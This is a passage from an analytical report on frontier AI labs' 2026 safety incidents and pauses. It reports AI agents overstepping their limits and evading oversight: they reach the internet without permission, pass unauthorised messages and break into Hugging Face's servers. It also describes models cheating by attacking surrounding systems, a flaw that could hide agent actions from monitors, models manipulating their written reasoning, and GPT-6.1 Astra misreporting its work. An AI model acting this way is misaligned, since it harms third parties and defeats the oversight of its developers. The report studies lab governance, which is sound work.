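The warning signs began on 12 May, when an agent left the first message. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but those in charge of the response when the software store crashed in early July did not grasp its significance. They unknowingly wiped the messages when they repaired the store, and the tests resumed. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day, 55 days after the first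 unauthorised internet access.

OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common as the run went on. This supports Barak's expectation that milder failures come before severe ones. It also supports his fear that people will not act on the milder ones, although the staff OpenAI describes failed to pass on a warning rather than explaining it away.

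The incident also reversed the usual order of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had good protections on its public products but had not applied them to these tests. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the public product's settings cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

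The framework requires a model to be protected during development only once it reaches the Critical level, so this requirement did not cover the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company had already seen a much less serious version in its long-horizon model, which got round its restrictions to post work on a public site.

### Astra and the August pauses

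On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a second model, Astra, which was still unreleased and had not been involved in the break-in. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI responded by pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and by monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

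The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during development at this level, and to pause only if they are missing. Fortune (2026) reported this more strictly, as a commitment to pause development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

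OpenAI had more warning in biology, where it announced extra safeguards and testing in June 2025 as its models were approaching High. With Astra, it was responding to a capability that the model might already have. The framework lets OpenAI forecast and prepare when capabilities grow gradually, but this only works if OpenAI makes the forecast before it has the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it made the decision mainly because of the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible rating, and that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the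 new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

OpenAI tied the length of the delays to its new requirements. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said that staff could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. After a surprise, this rule is better than a fixed-length pause because nobody can know beforehand how long the repairs will take.

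The new monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Sol was rated High, one level below Critical, so OpenAI was now protecting models at that lower level during their development. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored activity. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. An agent could therefore have about an hour to act after the system first detects the behaviour.

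OpenAI's research continued during the slowdown. *Fortune* reported in September that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, when the largest run was still on hold. Holding back the biggest runs limits how strong the next model can become, but a company can still find better methods and apply them when the run restarts. After a long hold, the next model could differ from the last by more than usual. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping.

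### Confirmation and release

OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company judged its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later and initially planned to give only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities.

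Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release, much less than the six months assumed for building protections in the earlier example of a safety buffer. But OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and Astra's safeguards extended those. A company whose first High model was also its first Critical model would have had no such base. The episode is therefore some of the best practical evidence that learning from intermediate models works.

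OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident to test Astra. It built a simulation in which a model facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Running without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, though the company already knew about this kind of failure. OpenAI now also requires models of Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

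### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and restarted them on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

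During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to reach the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses before resuming training. It reported that none of the routes let agents easily reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

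The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an earlier pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

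OpenAI has also shortened its reaction time. According to the Chinese news site ITHome, it has built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a person's instruction. That addresses part of Filan's question about fast progress, but understanding what went wrong and repairing it still took 11 days in September.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that a less lazy model, one that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, is more useful but also more likely to overstep. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Neither of Jain's reasons for withholding it was about how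 much its general capabilities had increased.

| Date | Trigger | What OpenAI did | Duration | Was a jump the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Models broke into Hugging Face | Stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Partly restored fairly quickly, the rest case by case | No |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Until each piece of work complied; much of it was still paused on 18 August | No, but it cited "significant advancements" |
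| Disclosed 18 August | The break-in and Astra's possible rating | Paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | No, but it cited rapid internal progress |
| Disclosed 18 August | The same | Held back its largest planned run | Until 28 August | No, but it cited rapid internal progress |
| 3 September | Astra confirmed as Critical | Released Astra with limited access to its advanced cyber abilities | No end date given | No |
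| 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | No |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authority and on reporting its work | Withheld the model | No release date given | No |

Most of these decisions followed something that had gone wrong, and only those about Astra were triggered by a threshold. A developer that slowed down only after a jump in capabilities would have had no reason to make any of them. But none of them shows OpenAI changing its plans because a forecast of a model's capabilities had failed. Nothing in this record suggests that OpenAI would respond differently from usual if a model leapt far ahead of trend without crossing a threshold or misbehaving.

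### OpenAI's rules after the summer

OpenAI accepted in August that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers.

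This is close to Albanie's idea of halting for lack of a strong safety case. Such a review lets a company respond to a jump in capabilities without first identifying it as one, because an unexpectedly strong model would make the old safety arguments less convincing. It would also have applied to the Hugging Face model, which was below Critical. Much depends on who conducts the review, and OpenAI makes the judgement itself. Its decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee.

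Outside experts welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but did not think such decisions should rest with the company. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that independent, government-approved regulators should also monitor and verify safety, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought it "kind of crazy" that companies were still developing these capabilities after the previous months' incidents.

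### Pachocki's capability jumps

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the systems of the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" if development continued on its present path. This looks like a reversal for the company, which in March 2025 had written of AI growing steadily more useful.

Pachocki appears to be comparing the next few years with the three since mid-2023, when OpenAI first became confident that it could scale up reasoning models. He attributes progress over several years mainly to growing compute, and regards most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. That fits Google DeepMind's assumption that capability follows inputs, even if capability changes enormously over calendar time. He also writes that OpenAI's training runs still sometimes surprise its researchers, and that the results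 become harder to interpret as models improve.

Pachocki departs further from the 2025 statement on what a developer should do. He still wants to build up safety cases step by step, and he thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI systems. But he also says that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That would mean delaying the next model, whereas the 2025 statement lists ways to restrict a finished one.

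His main reason is that a central safeguard is weakening. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, and Pachocki gives three causes for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which blurs the line it wants to keep around the reasoning.
- They are becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning.
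- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

None of these requires a jump in AI capabilities, since a safeguard can become unreliable through a series of small improvements. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He also believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

He partly admits a tension in his position. He does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, yet OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He wants governments or outside auditors to turn company frameworks into mandatory safety standards, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime. In 2023 Altman expected that companies would need to coordinate a slowdown at critical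 moments. CBS News reported that he has now endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down and submit its models to external evaluation.

In its posts on the Hugging Face incident, Astra and the August slowdown, OpenAI neither mentions the March 2025 statement nor withdraws the claim that progress is continuous. Pachocki doesn't either. OpenAI has revised other documents, including the Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that one aim of the October revision was to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations. That would be useful after a jump in capabilities, but OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new guide.

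### Google DeepMind and Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted access to its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the start. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced it on 30 September as a model for programming, professional work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). He wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The first users were trusted cybersecurity specialists. Google planned to add paying customers next and then the wider public, and it also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access scheme, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported.

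This is iterative deployment applied to a dangerous ability, and it also gives defenders a head start. The head start matters most if competitors are about to release models of similar strength, because software companies can fix only the flaws they have had time to find.

Google published a long safety report in October, along with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google describes a "significant step up" in dangerous capabilities over earlier Gemini models. Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching three thresholds: those for cyberattacks and for biological information that could help cause severe harm, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

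A model that nears several thresholds at once is harder to deal with than one that nears them one at a time, because each danger needs its own protections. For example, a filter that blocks help with pathogens does not stop a model from evading its overseers. Shah and colleagues also regard general surprises as worse than narrow ones, and warnings in three fields look more general than a warning in one. But Google compared Argon with its own earlier models, not with a forecast, so its "step up" does not show that progress departed from its trend. Mowshowitz found most of the results unsurprising. He thought Argon was a substantial advance for Google but still preferred the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. This suggests that a large step for one company can be ordinary for the industry.

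Google also checked whether AI was speeding up its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it and people remained involved. If that is right, Google DeepMind had not yet reached the point at which Albanie expected it to reassess its safeguards at ever shorter intervals. METR found a marked acceleration at Anthropic in roughly the same period. The two companies may really differ, but Google was assessing itself.

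Axios reported in August that all the leading AI companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. The day before Argon was announced, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other executives signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, promising to oversee the risks of their own systems. Neither the letter nor the agreement specifies what Google DeepMind should do if approximate continuity fails. The reasons Google gave for restricting Argon, mainly the danger that hackers would misuse it, would apply equally if capabilities had risen exactly as Google expected.

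Google's assessments increasingly depend on overall judgement, and Mowshowitz sees the same trend at the other large companies. Staff run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. They can therefore take a surprising result seriously even when no single score has crossed a threshold, but they can also dismiss a surprising result. Mowshowitz thought the companies' practical decisions had been reasonable so far, though "no one is willing to commit to anything".
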